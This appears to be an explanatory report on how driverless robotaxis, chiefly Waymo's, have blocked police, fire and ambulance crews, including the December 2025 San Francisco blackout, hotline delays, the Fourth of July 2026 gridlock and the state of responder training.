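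In a more recent case, on 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past the California Highway Patrol while it was slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris. Officers blocked the car with their patrol cars until it stayed back, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. The patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, and Waymo had not responded to NBC Bay Area's questions when the station reported it. No one published how long it took to block the car, but the officers could act without waiting for an answer from the company.

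Some driverless cars leave a scene by themselves. In Hollywood, a Waymo carrying at least one passenger drove past flares into a fire scene, stayed for about ten minutes, then made a U-turn and left. The ten-minute estimate comes from witnesses who spoke to the television station KABC, as relayed by The Western Journal's *Another Self-Driving Car Goes Rogue in California*.

### The times side by side

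| Case | Car in the way | Company reached | Control released | Road clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Beach, 7 June 2023 | Reported at 7:47 a.m. | Unknown | After more than 8 minutes, including the time to reach Waymo | Unknown |
| Chinatown, 8 January 2025, first car | About 6:40 p.m. | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but after the limousines moved |
| Chinatown, 8 January 2025, second car | Just after 7 p.m. | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
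| Interstate 280, August 2025 | Unknown | Waymo called 911 itself, time unknown | Unknown | About 30 minutes, from an uncertain start |
| Austin shooting, 1 March 2026 | Before the video begins | Within about 30 seconds of the officer's arrival | Less than a minute later | Within 2 minutes of the officer's arrival |
| Dallas explosion, 28 May 2026 | Before the deputy arrived | More than 1 minute after he pressed the button | 2 minutes 8 seconds later | About 3.5 minutes after he approached |
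| Las Vegas, Zoox, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Impossible, as the cars have no steering wheel | About 10 minutes, by Zoox's account |
| Austin hotel, 14 September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Where the minutes went

Only the Austin and Dallas scenes can be compared step by step. The Austin officer got the car off the road about 90 seconds after arriving, while Banda, in Dallas, took about 210 seconds. About 50 of the 120 extra seconds passed before anyone at Waymo answered Banda, and about 70 passed afterwards, so a faster answer alone would have removed less than half of the difference.

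The Austin officer scanned the code straight away, which is the procedure for responders in Waymo's training guide. Banda first tried talking to the car and then grabbing its wheel, but that can't have taken much more than 20 seconds. He spent most of the time before contact waiting for an answer after he pressed the button. That wait was more than twice California's current 30-second limit, which does not apply in Texas.

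After contact, the assistant in Dallas spent more than 30 seconds trying to get the car going before turning to manual mode and asking for the badge number. Asking for it during the remote attempt would have saved Banda some time, because Waymo could have released the car as soon as the attempt failed. Everything else, including the identity check and the release, took about a minute and a half at most.

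Remote attempts also took time at other scenes. They account for most of the two minutes on 5 June in North Beach, where the firefighter was already sitting in the car and talking to Waymo. In Las Vegas, remote help was part of a ten-minute delay, but Zoox had no quicker option for the police. On Interstate 280, the remote attempt came before the 911 call, so the published half hour may not include it.

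In North Beach on 7 June, the crew had to knock on the windows to find someone to talk to. That search and the release together took the eight minutes, and nobody can now tell how long each took. For the first Chinatown car, clearing the limousines was at least part of the delay. The records of the second car and the hotel standoff have too little detail to show which steps took the time.

Several things helped in Austin, the best-documented fast clearance. An officer was there within half a minute of the start of the video, he knew how to reach Waymo, the release worked, and a garage was close by. The officer on Interstate 280 had to take the driverless car to a park-and-ride lot, which would have added time even if Waymo had released it immediately.

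### Which cases come to light

These cases are not a fair sample of how long robotaxis block responders. Most are public because a crew wrote a complaint, a bystander or body camera was filming, or a journalist requested records. Both cases with good timings happened near events in which people died, which attract cameras and reporters. People have little reason to record a case in which a firefighter waves a Waymo on and it leaves in ten seconds.

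In April 2023, a San Francisco fire official wrote beside a report that many more incidents were going unreported, and told battalion chiefs to make sure crews reported them. Most of the department's 55 reports date from May 2023 or later, when incidents were being recorded more often, happening more often, or both, according to Mission Local (2023).

Many more incidents have been counted than timed. Guessing Headlights cites a 2023 San Francisco tally of nearly 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars in 2022 and 2023, compared with 50 written police reports. Austin received complaints about 172 incidents involving Waymos between July 2024 and early March 2026, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). Most of these probably have nothing to do with emergencies. TechCrunch found at least six cases in which responders took control of a Waymo during an emergency.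 One may have been in Atlanta, where a responder had to disengage a Waymo that drove into a crime scene in February 2026, but The Machine Herald does not say how long that took.

The missing quick cases make robotaxis look slower to clear than they usually are. But some of the recorded times are too short because the crew stopped waiting. On 4 May 2023, Engine 36 set off from its station at 9:42 p.m. and found a driverless car blocking the doors. The crew was still trying to move the car at 9:45, when a chief cancelled the call. The car drove away only after the engine had backed into the station. If the call had been a house fire, the crew would have kept trying, and the report might show a much longer time.

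In June 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department introduced a form for driverless-car incidents with a box for the company's response time. These entries can also be misleading, and an average of them would be meaningless. When a Waymo lurched toward a firefighter outside Truck 3's station on 2 July, a representative spoke to the officer through the car within minutes, and the whole incident was over in three to four minutes. The form lists the response time as "1 Day", apparently because Waymo made a follow-up call the next afternoon.

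The companies could resolve most of the uncertainty about these times, because their systems should record when a car stopped, when a call came in, and when a person took the wheel. So far they have released times only for single cases, such as under three minutes for Waymo in Austin and ten minutes for Zoox in Las Vegas. No company publishes the times for all of its cases, so readers can't tell whether either time is typical.

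## When many cars stop at once

Waymo had someone free to take the call in Austin and Dallas, but it often did not in San Francisco on the evening of 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and Waymos were stopped at dark traffic lights from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset.

SFMTA's February 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission gives the fullest account of how this affected emergency crews. Waymo had sent the commission its own account two weeks earlier. SFMTA uses Waymo's counts of cars and stops, but the two disagree about when the trouble began and how much of it the city had to handle.

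### How dark traffic lights overwhelmed the staff

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's post about the outage, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits at the intersection until someone answers. Waymo added this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages.

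By Waymo's account, its cars had no notable trouble when the first signals went dark around noon. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At 4 p.m. it told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to the newspaper's report, reprinted in Mass Transit as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). An hour later, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, the assistants fell behind, and some cars stayed at their intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

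A backlog like this can build quickly even if everyone works at normal speed. Suppose 20 assistants are free to confirm dark signals and each confirmation takes a minute, so they can handle 20 requests a minute. If 25 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After ten minutes, 50 cars are waiting, and the last of them will get an answer in two and a half minutes. Each waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars travel in long lines and that the rest get stuck if the first one doesn't know what to do.

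Those figures are only an illustration, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took. The real number may not have been very large. If the cars had asked about all 7,000 signals in the three hours after 5 p.m., about 39 requests would have arrived each minute. Waymo reported having about 70 assistants on duty two months later. With that many people, each assistant would have received one request every 1.8 minutes, and Waymo says a typical exchange takes seconds. So these requests probably took much longer than usual, or only some of the assistants, who were also helping cars in other cities, were certified to answer them.

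Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that the software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, blamed the design of the check. Axios reported that she told a federal safety forum that the usual redundancy had been counterproductive, and that in such conditions a car should proceed on its own assessment even without an answer. Both explanations fit the timeline, because the check produced the requests and Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests began to back up.

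At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's managers gave two reasons for that hour. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response programme, said the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The company also found that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets, and the city received most reports of stalled cars after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. An empty Waymo on its way to a depot still has to cross dark intersections, and the same question can come up at each one.

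### Three crews that met a stalled Waymo

The San Francisco Fire Department's dispatch records show three cases that day in which a Waymo got in the way of its crews.

Dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m., well before the surge that Waymo dates to 5 p.m. The first unit arrived two minutes later to find a Waymo blocking traffic. More units were coming and needed the space, so firefighters left their normal duties to move the car. SFMTA does not say how long this took. Fast Company magazine examined city records and put it at several minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of the magazine's investigation.

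At 5:14 p.m., dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th streets, but a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not say why the crew could not turn back, whether another ambulance went instead, or what happened to the patient.

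The third case was a fire in Chinatown, near Grant Avenue and Saint Louis Alley. San Francisco can send robotaxi companies an emergency geofencing message, which tells them to keep their cars out of an area or take them out of it. The city calls these "avoid the area" messages, and it sent two for this fire:

- **5:32 p.m.** Dispatchers send firefighters and the first message.
- **5:36 p.m.** The first unit arrives.
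- **5:37 p.m.** The city sends the second message.
- **5:43 p.m.** A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo that is completely blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. A Waymo has blocked another unit on its way to the fire.
- **5:45 p.m.** A dispatcher reports being on hold.
- **5:46 p.m.** Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of her cars is keeping a fire truck from the fire.
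- **5:53 p.m.** The dispatcher is still on hold, 21 minutes after the first message.

SFMTA does not record when the street was clear. The messages may have been useless in this case, since telling a company to keep its cars away does not help a car that is already there and waiting for an answer.

### Thirty-one calls to the hotline

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged just under three and a half. SFMTA could not document the hold times in detail but said dispatchers were on hold for a large majority of the total time, including most of the 53-minute call.

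In effect, the hotline occupied one dispatcher for half of those five hours. The emergency department could hardly spare one, because 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average. Few of those calls concerned robotaxis. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, up from the usual 507, as people got stuck in elevators and alarms went off in buildings without power.

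According to SFCTA, Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The event response team, which talks to responders, is part of the same remote staff. The same overload therefore affected both cars' requests for help with traffic lights and firefighters' calls, which had far higher stakes.

The hotline had already failed six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco activated its Emergency Operations Center and sent the companies several messages about areas to avoid. Between 3 and 7 o'clock, dispatchers called Waymo five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. The calls averaged more than seven and a half minutes, longer than during the blackout. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, which the city had never needed before.

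Lurie's phone was also the faster way to reach Waymo in December. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the emergency department, said he reached the company's leadership "pretty immediately". But he had trouble finding out what Waymo had done. He sent five messages in three hours, and Mawakana answered the early ones with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 p.m., after the two had spoken by phone, she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 and were supposed to have told him. A mayor can report a handful of street corners this way but not the locations of dozens of cars, and most fire crews cannot text a chief executive.

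### What the numbers count

Waymo at first refused to give the number of stops. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo representative Jack Stoddard, speaking at a state regulator's conference on 9 January 2026, said only that stalled cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances". Three weeks later, Waymo released three key figures, which people have often confused since.

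| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymos that drove in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stoppage events in that area and period | Waymo |
| Over 96% | Share of those stoppage events that ended with the car driving on by itself | Waymo |
| 42 | Separate incidents at known locations that people reported to the city between 2 p.m. and midnight | SFMTA |
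| 2 | Cars that responders moved by hand, as far as Waymo knows | Waymo |
| At least 4 | Incidents in which responders recorded moving stalled cars | SFMTA |

Only 829 Waymos were in the area, so the 1,593 stops average about 1.9 per car. Some cars may not have stopped at all, while others stopped at one dark intersection after another. The most common mistake is to treat the number of stops as the number of cars. SFCTA did this in its summary of the March hearing. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, reported nearly 1,600 frozen Waymos.

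A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot continue without outside help. Waymo argues that the total of 1,593 overstates its effect on traffic, because it may include cars waiting in a jam or behind another stationary vehicle. It also says it cannot tell whether a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. That is a reasonable objection to using the total as a count of blocked streets.

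The 96% figure has the opposite weakness, because a car that blocked an intersection for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success, just like one that waited two minutes at the kerb. Waymo has not released the duration of the stops. Each lasted at least two minutes, so the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total, and possibly several times that.

The remaining 4% of the stops is about 64, which SFMTA took as the maximum that could have needed manual retrieval. Waymo spokesperson Ethan Teicher told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that responders had moved a car twice, also a total of 64. SFCTA's count of at least 63 is consistent with that.

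Waymo and SFMTA disagree more seriously about how many cars responders moved. Waymo counted two cars that responders "disengaged and manually moved" in the blackout area before 11 p.m. SFMTA counted at least four incidents before midnight in which responders wrote that they had relocated a car. Police sometimes got a Waymo out of an intersection without driving it, which SFMTA could have counted but Waymo would not have. SFMTA also thinks its own figure is far too low, because its staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. SFMTA's figure is therefore the better guide to how much work fell on responders, though Waymo's may still be right for the number of cars they drove.

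The 42 reported incidents were up from six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter involved more than one driverless car. GSMinfo reports that Fast Company found that six Waymos had blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven had blocked a road at Alamo Square. In seven of the 42 incidents, Waymos delayed the city's buses or trams, in one case for 41 minutes.

### What Waymo changed and what it would not promise

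Waymo's managers apologised for the blackout when the Board of Supervisors' Land Use and Transportation Committee questioned them on 2 March 2026. Cooper called the company's delay in establishing clear communication with the city "unacceptable". By then Waymo had changed several things, most of which aim to stop the queue from forming:

- A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so managers can act sooner.
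- Staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there get the information directly and, as Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing, "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Wang reported.
- Waymo has given the people who answer the hotline more training and set up a form of triage to rank urgent problems.
- It has improved its ability to add staff during a major incident.
- It keeps a line of communication open during large-scale events, Cooper said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

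Marking a blackout region is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it removes the cars' questions instead of hiring people to answer them. But it also removes a human check in the very conditions Waymo designed it for. During the December outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. A car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal, so it would have to recognise the officer without help or still be able to request help from a person.

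Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people Waymo had added to handle surges. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in a San Francisco emergency. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the blackout and that Waymo could increase the supply of assistants as demand rose. The location probably mattered little, but Jain's claim about supply is harder to accept, because Waymo plainly had not added assistants fast enough in December.

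The fire and emergency departments had both recommended connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages to Waymo's software. Cooper would not commit to that either, but he offered to discuss it after the hearing. With such a connection, a message about the Grant Avenue fire could have reached every nearby Waymo without anyone making a phone call.

Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED the next day that Waymo's support operation was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. The operation faced a bigger test four months later.

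### The Fourth of July 2026

Waymo knew about this event in advance. More than 100,000 people were coming to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The company sent an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center and agreed to restrict where riders could call a car. The fire chief, Dean Crispen, told The New York Times that Waymo also had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles.

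Reports of stalled Waymos reached the centre more than two hours before the show began at 9:30 p.m. Waymo needed two hours to clear the cars that had run out of power, according to a letter from the city's emergency department cited by The Star. CBS News reported that some removals took three to four hours, so the figures may cover different cars.

More than 30 Waymos also got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours, KQED reported. After the show, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes in the Presidio, a former army post beside the Golden Gate Bridge, and trapped city shuttle buses. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes a passenger who described "just a row of Waymos" and no ordinary cars. Waymo blamed extreme congestion, among other factors, and acknowledged that its cars had added to it.

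With a Waymo liaison in the room, the city no longer had the problem that had frustrated dispatchers in December. But the liaison could not recharge a battery or get a tow truck through a crowd. Manual mode doesn't help with a flat battery either, so the team that could take control of stuck cars could not help with these. Waymo needed tow trucks or mobile chargers in the area before the roads filled up. It could also have kept cars with a low charge out of the district that afternoon.

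Many people in the area lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 News that a car cannot get help if it cannot reach the company, and that even with a connection, a few dozen assistants cannot free 100 stuck cars at once. ABC7 News did not report how many of the stalled Waymos had lost their connection.

Heavy rain disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November. The company tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One Waymo still blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole streets, and another broke down at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) reported several blocked intersections before the pause.

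That looks better than the result in December, and reducing the fleet early probably helped, but a morning storm and an evening blackout are too different to compare fairly. Neither Waymo nor the city appears to have published hotline wait times for that day.

### Why one call per car breaks down

The normal procedure deals with cars one at a time, so the work grows with the number of cars. If responders had called about each of the 64 retrievals in the blackout and each call had taken the average five minutes, the calls alone would have taken more than five hours in total. Ten employees could have handled them in about half an hour if no other city was calling. Each call would also have kept a dispatcher or firefighter on the line.

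Waymo can normally get by with a small team because its cars get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons. A blackout or a crowd can stop many of them at once, so the company can't judge how many people it needs from an average day. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, about five times as many as now. If the same share of them stalled in a similar blackout, Waymo would need about five times as many people to clear them at the same speed.

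Hiring enough people to handle a disaster would be expensive, since they would have little to do for months at a time. Letting one request cover many cars would be cheaper. A dispatcher could ask Waymo to clear Grant Avenue between two cross streets, and Waymo could work out which of its cars were there. The company already tracks its fleet, so a firefighter at Fisherman's Wharf shouldn't have to read out six licence plates. In a line of Waymos, moving the front car may be enough, and Waymo's staff can identify that car more easily than a caller can.

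During an emergency, Waymo could also send the city a live map of its stalled cars, showing how long each had been there and whether anyone was on the way to it. Dispatchers would not have to call back for an arrival time, as they did for the ambulance, and Lurie would not have had to wait until 8:24 p.m. to learn which streets were clear. The map would have to be accurate, and tow operators in Los Angeles complain that Waymo's locations are sometimes wrong.

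Companies should deal first with cars that are blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, even if calls about other cars came in earlier. Waymo's new triage system may do this, but the company has not explained how it ranks calls. A separate phone line for emergencies in progress would be a simple safeguard, as long as the people answering it did not also have to handle requests for guidance from cars.

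None of this helps if the phones are down or the batteries are flat. In those cases, Waymo needs people and equipment already in the area, and responders need a way to move a car without calling anyone. Having fewer cars on the road also helps. In the blackout, 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the end of service, and any car parked at the kerb in that time would not have needed rescuing from an intersection. Stopping early strands passengers and loses Waymo fares, sometimes for an outage that ends ten minutes later. Taking cars off the road in stages as waiting times rose would strand fewer passengers and lose fewer fares.

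SFMTA asked the state to require an emergency plan from each company, scaled to the size of its fleet and the area it serves. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, update the plans as their services expand, and test them in tabletop exercises or, if a city asked, on the road. If a city asked, companies would also have to report how many cars had stalled, where, and for how long. SFCTA is working with its counterpart in neighbouring Contra Costa County to use a federal grant for shared protocols and tools. The supervisors asked Waymo to take part.

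Waymo's figures don't show how long it would take to clear a route for a fire engine when many cars stop at once. The city could test this on the road by having the company park 50 cars across a district, disconnecting half of its remote staff, and timing how long it takes to clear a route.

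## Training police officers and firefighters

A road test like that would also give crews some practice. Most of the training they get now is a session of 90 minutes or less, a short video, or a page of instructions from their own department.

### What Waymo teaches

Waymo aims to hold hands-on sessions with local police, fire and ambulance services well before it opens to the public in a city. On 18 February 2026, it took a car to Tampa Fire Rescue's training facility to show it to the department's executive staff, the city's police and the county fire service, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Tampa officials get firsthand look at Waymo vehicles ahead of launch*. Executives seldom have to move a stalled car, so a session like this helps mainly if they pass on what they learned or invite Waymo back to train their crews.

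Training also continues after the cars arrive. In Coral Gables, near Miami, police officers, firefighters and paramedics have been practising how to communicate with the cars, get inside, disable them and move them, according to Gazeta News' *Polícia da Flórida recebe treinamento para lidar com carros sem motorista* (2026). Driverless cars had already caused some trouble in South Florida. In April a Waymo stopped in the road after a patrol car switched on its emergency lights, and in July several driverless cars stopped on the Venetian Causeway and held up traffic.

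Rob Patrick, who runs the programme, described the sessions to the California Public Utilities Commission in August 2023. The full version takes 90 minutes in a classroom and finishes at a car, where responders can try the buttons. A 20- to 30-minute version covers the same topics in less depth. Patrick's team took the training to police stations at 5 in the morning, 3 in the afternoon and 10 at night to reach each shift. Audiences ranged from four officers at a station to 400 people at a national conference.

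The topics were:

- how the software works, and how it differs from driver assistance in an ordinary car
- how the car reacts to sirens, flashing lights and emergency scenes
- how to reach Waymo and ask for manual mode
- what to do if a passenger is incapacitated or someone outside attacks the car
- how to cut people out, disconnect the power and deal with a fire
- where to find the car's documents and how to follow up an investigation

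A 20-minute session leaves a little over three minutes for each of these topics. Moving a stalled car is only part of one, although it is the job San Francisco's crews complain about most.

Waymo's training team in 2023 had four members, including Patrick: two retired California Highway Patrol captains, a retired police chief and a retired FBI supervisor. None came from the fire service, but more than 500 of the about 900 people they had trained in San Francisco's police and fire departments were firefighters. Patrick said firefighters were easier to gather in one place.

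### The online course

In December 2025, Waymo launched a free online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices. GHSA (2025) described three modules:

1. What Waymo's cars are, where they operate and how they respond to police and emergency operations.
2. How to approach a car and interact with it.
3. How to get passengers out and disconnect the battery safely.

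The whole course takes 30 minutes or less, by GHSA's estimate. Anyone who passes a short quiz at the end can download a certificate.

For *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*, a journalist completed all of Waymo's course except the quiz. The course taught responders to recognise a white Jaguar with "Waymo" signs and a large set of sensors on the roof. Recognising the model matters more now that Waymo has a second one, the Ojai van. The course came out five months before the van began carrying riders, so people who took it early probably learned to recognise only the Jaguar.

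The course can reach people whom Waymo's trainers are unlikely to visit, such as tow-truck operators and volunteer firefighters in neighboring towns. However, it cannot let them practice finding a button or talking to Waymo's staff, and a quiz taken right after the lesson doesn't measure what a firefighter will remember a year later.

### A bulletin for Culver City's officers

Some departments write their own instructions. The Culver City Police Department issued its bulletin on 9 August 2024, two days after Waymo expanded its Los Angeles service in and around the city. The bulletin is short enough to read at the start of a shift. Officers learn from it how the car behaves after a collision, how to call Waymo and request manual mode, and where to find the registration and insurance papers, which are behind both front sun visors.

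The bulletin doesn't tell officers that an open door stops the Jaguar from driving itself, or how to check whether the car is in Park. An officer who had read only the bulletin could ask Waymo to release the car but might shut the door too early, a problem that one more line would have fixed.

### What Cruise taught

Cruise told the state commission at the same August 2023 meeting that it had been talking to San Francisco's police and firefighters about its cars since March 2020. Its in-person sessions lasted 30 to 90 minutes. It also made an 18-minute video, then a three-and-a-half-minute version because the departments wanted something shorter. The company said it had trained all the commanders of the city's police stations and held two sessions in the districts for dozens of officers. It had kept no record of how many responders attended.

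One video showed firefighters cutting a Cruise car open with hydraulic rescue tools. Robert Mason, the judge presiding over the meeting, said he was alarmed by how many people the job took. Darius Luttropp, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, said the department had wanted that lesson because, when the companies first approached it in 2019 and 2020, it expected the cars to get out of the way by themselves and so worried about crashes and high-voltage batteries. The training did teach crews some useful facts, such as the weight of the equipment on a Cruise car's roof, which was over 300 pounds.

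By 2023, crews were instead dealing with cars that drove into fire scenes or stopped in front of engines. Luttropp said the training did not cover what crews were seeing in the streets. The videos still included instructions to make phone calls, but firefighters generally don't carry phones and don't want to take them into water or smoke. Waymo and Cruise had recently made improvements that were too new to appear in the videos.

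Cruise planned to visit all ten district police stations within a few months and hold a joint exercise with the fire department on Treasure Island. Less than three months later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, so officers who had learned the company's procedures had little further use for them.

### What Tesla and Zoox offer

Tesla publishes guides for first responders, who can also email the company to request in-person or virtual training, according to its *First Responder Information for Robotaxi*. In late May 2025, about a month before Tesla's service opened in Austin, the city's fire department was still waiting for the guidebooks and hands-on training, Fortune (2025) reported. Tesla had just driven one of its cars alongside emergency vehicles on a closed street there. An Austin police representative later confirmed that police, fire and transit workers had received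 training before the launch, according to Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. Tesla did not tell the Post how many people it had trained.

According to the City of Dallas' *Launch of Tesla Robotaxi Services* (2026), Tesla intended to give Dallas police and firefighters hands-on training but had not yet done so that April.

Zoox (2025) says it has held extensive training sessions with state and local responders in the areas where it operates. Responders can look over a test vehicle, ask questions and run through scenarios, and they have access to training materials afterwards. Zoox's account does not include attendance figures.

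### How far 40,000 people go

Waymo has published the most figures, and they have risen quickly:

| Date | People trained | Agencies | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, California only | 2,500 | Not given | Over 100 |
| Older copy of Waymo's web page | Over 8,500 | Over 75 | Over 240 |
| 2024 | Over 15,000 | Over 75 | Not given |
| Later copy of the page | Over 18,000 | Over 75 | Over 375 |
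| September 2025 | Over 20,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Mid-2026 | Over 35,000 | Over 150 | Not given |
| October 2026 | Over 40,000 | Not given | Not given |

The sessions seem to have grown too. In California they averaged about 25 people up to mid-2023. An earlier Waymo page gives a total of 8,500 people trained, and the company's Filipino-language page, *Mga First Responder*, gives 18,000. Between the two, Waymo trained about 9,500 people in 135 sessions, or about 70 per session. A few large conferences could account for much of the increase, but few people in a group of 70 get a turn in the driver's seat.

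In 2023, San Francisco's police and fire departments gave the commission rough estimates of how many of their members had been trained. Each department had about 1,800 members. Luttropp thought about a third of the fire department's members had received some training from at least one company, and Commander Nicole Jones put the police figure at about 800. Together that is roughly 1,400 of 3,600, or 39%, after more than two years of sessions.

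A fire crew may need only one member who knows the procedure. If a third of firefighters have the training and are spread randomly across crews, about 80% of four-person crews will include a trained member. If whole crews train together, as is likely when a company visits a station, only a third of crews will include one. A police officer patrolling alone has no colleague to ask, so police departments need to train a larger share of their officers to get the same coverage.

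For the country as a whole, only a crude estimate is possible. Waymo served 15 cities by October 2026. If each had as many police officers and firefighters as San Francisco, they would have 54,000 between them, and Waymo's 40,000 would be about three-quarters of that. The true share in those cities is probably lower, for several reasons:

- Waymo's count includes people from other agencies. In California these included the highway patrol, university police and park rangers.
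- The estimate leaves out ambulance crews who do not work for a fire department.
- Some of those who trained have since left. If 8% of staff leave each year, about 700 of the 900 people Waymo had trained in San Francisco by mid-2023 would still have been there three years later.
- The 40,000 may include people who took only the online course.

Those who remain may also have outdated knowledge. At least 20,000 people trained before the Ojai carried its first public riders, and some learned on the minivans, whose buttons worked differently.

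Help at a large fire often comes from other towns and agencies. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that the deputy constable who had to drive a Waymo away from the Dallas explosion worked for the county, so he would not have been trained even if the city had trained all its police officers and firefighters. Two months earlier, The Texas Tribune reported that Dallas's emergency officials were still working out their protocols for driverless cars, while San Antonio's police and firefighters had already received training.

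### Whether training works

The industry has its own guidance on what a good programme should include. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of vehicle companies, publishes "best practices" through SAE International, an engineering standards body. It released its first one on emergency crews in December 2020. At the time, the group warned that responders had no "common procedures" for dealing with driverless cars, Canadian Underwriter reported. AVSC (2020) defined the roles of the people involved and described the encounters they could expect.

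The group revised the document in April 2024. The new version, AVSC (2024), sets out a standard framework for the interaction plan that each company writes for responders, reorders the example situations by how dangerous they are, and adds a checklist. A companion document, AVSC (2025), covers what a driverless car should do immediately after a crash. These are recommendations, and AVSC lets each developer decide how to carry them out.

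TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, assessed Waymo's responder programme against the revised document in 2024. It found the programme consistent with industry standards, according to Waymo. TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests of whether the car could recognise an officer's instructions and handle an active accident scene.

The assessment gives some assurance that Waymo's programme covers what the industry thinks it should. But Waymo says it spent years helping to shape those practices, so the programme was judged partly by Waymo's own standards. The closed-course tests that Waymo described examined the car's abilities, not the responders'. Its announcement gives no results for how much people remembered, how quickly they could release a car or how soon Waymo's staff answered them. A later TÜV SÜD audit, announced by Waymo (2025), looked at how the company builds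 and manages its case that the cars are safe, rather than at responder training.

In early 2025, the US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local police, published a white paper with Virginia Tech's transportation institute and the International Association of Chiefs of Police. The research examined what officers know about driverless cars through a survey of 378 police officers and other responders, focus groups and interviews. A survey can identify gaps in officers' knowledge, but researchers would have to time road clearances to learn whether filling those gaps gets roads cleared sooner.

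Real incidents give only limited evidence of whether training helps. Captain Christa Stedman of Austin's ambulance service told The Texas Tribune that its responders train for stalled driverless cars and that the one near the March 2026 shooting was dealt with quickly. The officer who moved it went straight to the QR code, but other responders nearby tried hand signals first. In Dallas, training might have shown the deputy a faster way to call Waymo, but it could not have made the assistant release the car sooner.

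A department could test the effect of training at little cost. It could train half its crews, ask Waymo for a parked car, and time every crew from arriving at the car to driving it away, then repeat the exercise six months later. Recording the time Waymo takes separately would show how much of the delay training can remove.

### One procedure for every company

In 2023, a state commissioner asked San Francisco's representatives whether they wanted consistent training from all 41 companies with a California licence for driverless vehicles. Luttropp had not known there were so many. Jones said that if responders had to follow 41 different procedures in an emergency, "we will not be successful". Jarvis Murray of the Los Angeles transport department also asked for consistent training, and asked the companies to include traffic officers in it.

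Most of those companies were not running robotaxis, so an officer has less to learn than the figure of 41 suggests. The Texas Department of Public Safety lists 18 plans, which is still more than most officers could memorise.

Waymo's lawyer, Mari Davidson, suggested standardising the format of the companies' plans as a first step. That would help a training officer compare them but do little for a firefighter at the car. The plans from Tesla and Zoox (2025) already both cover how to contact the company, get to the passengers and remove the vehicle, but the steps differ, including what a QR code does.

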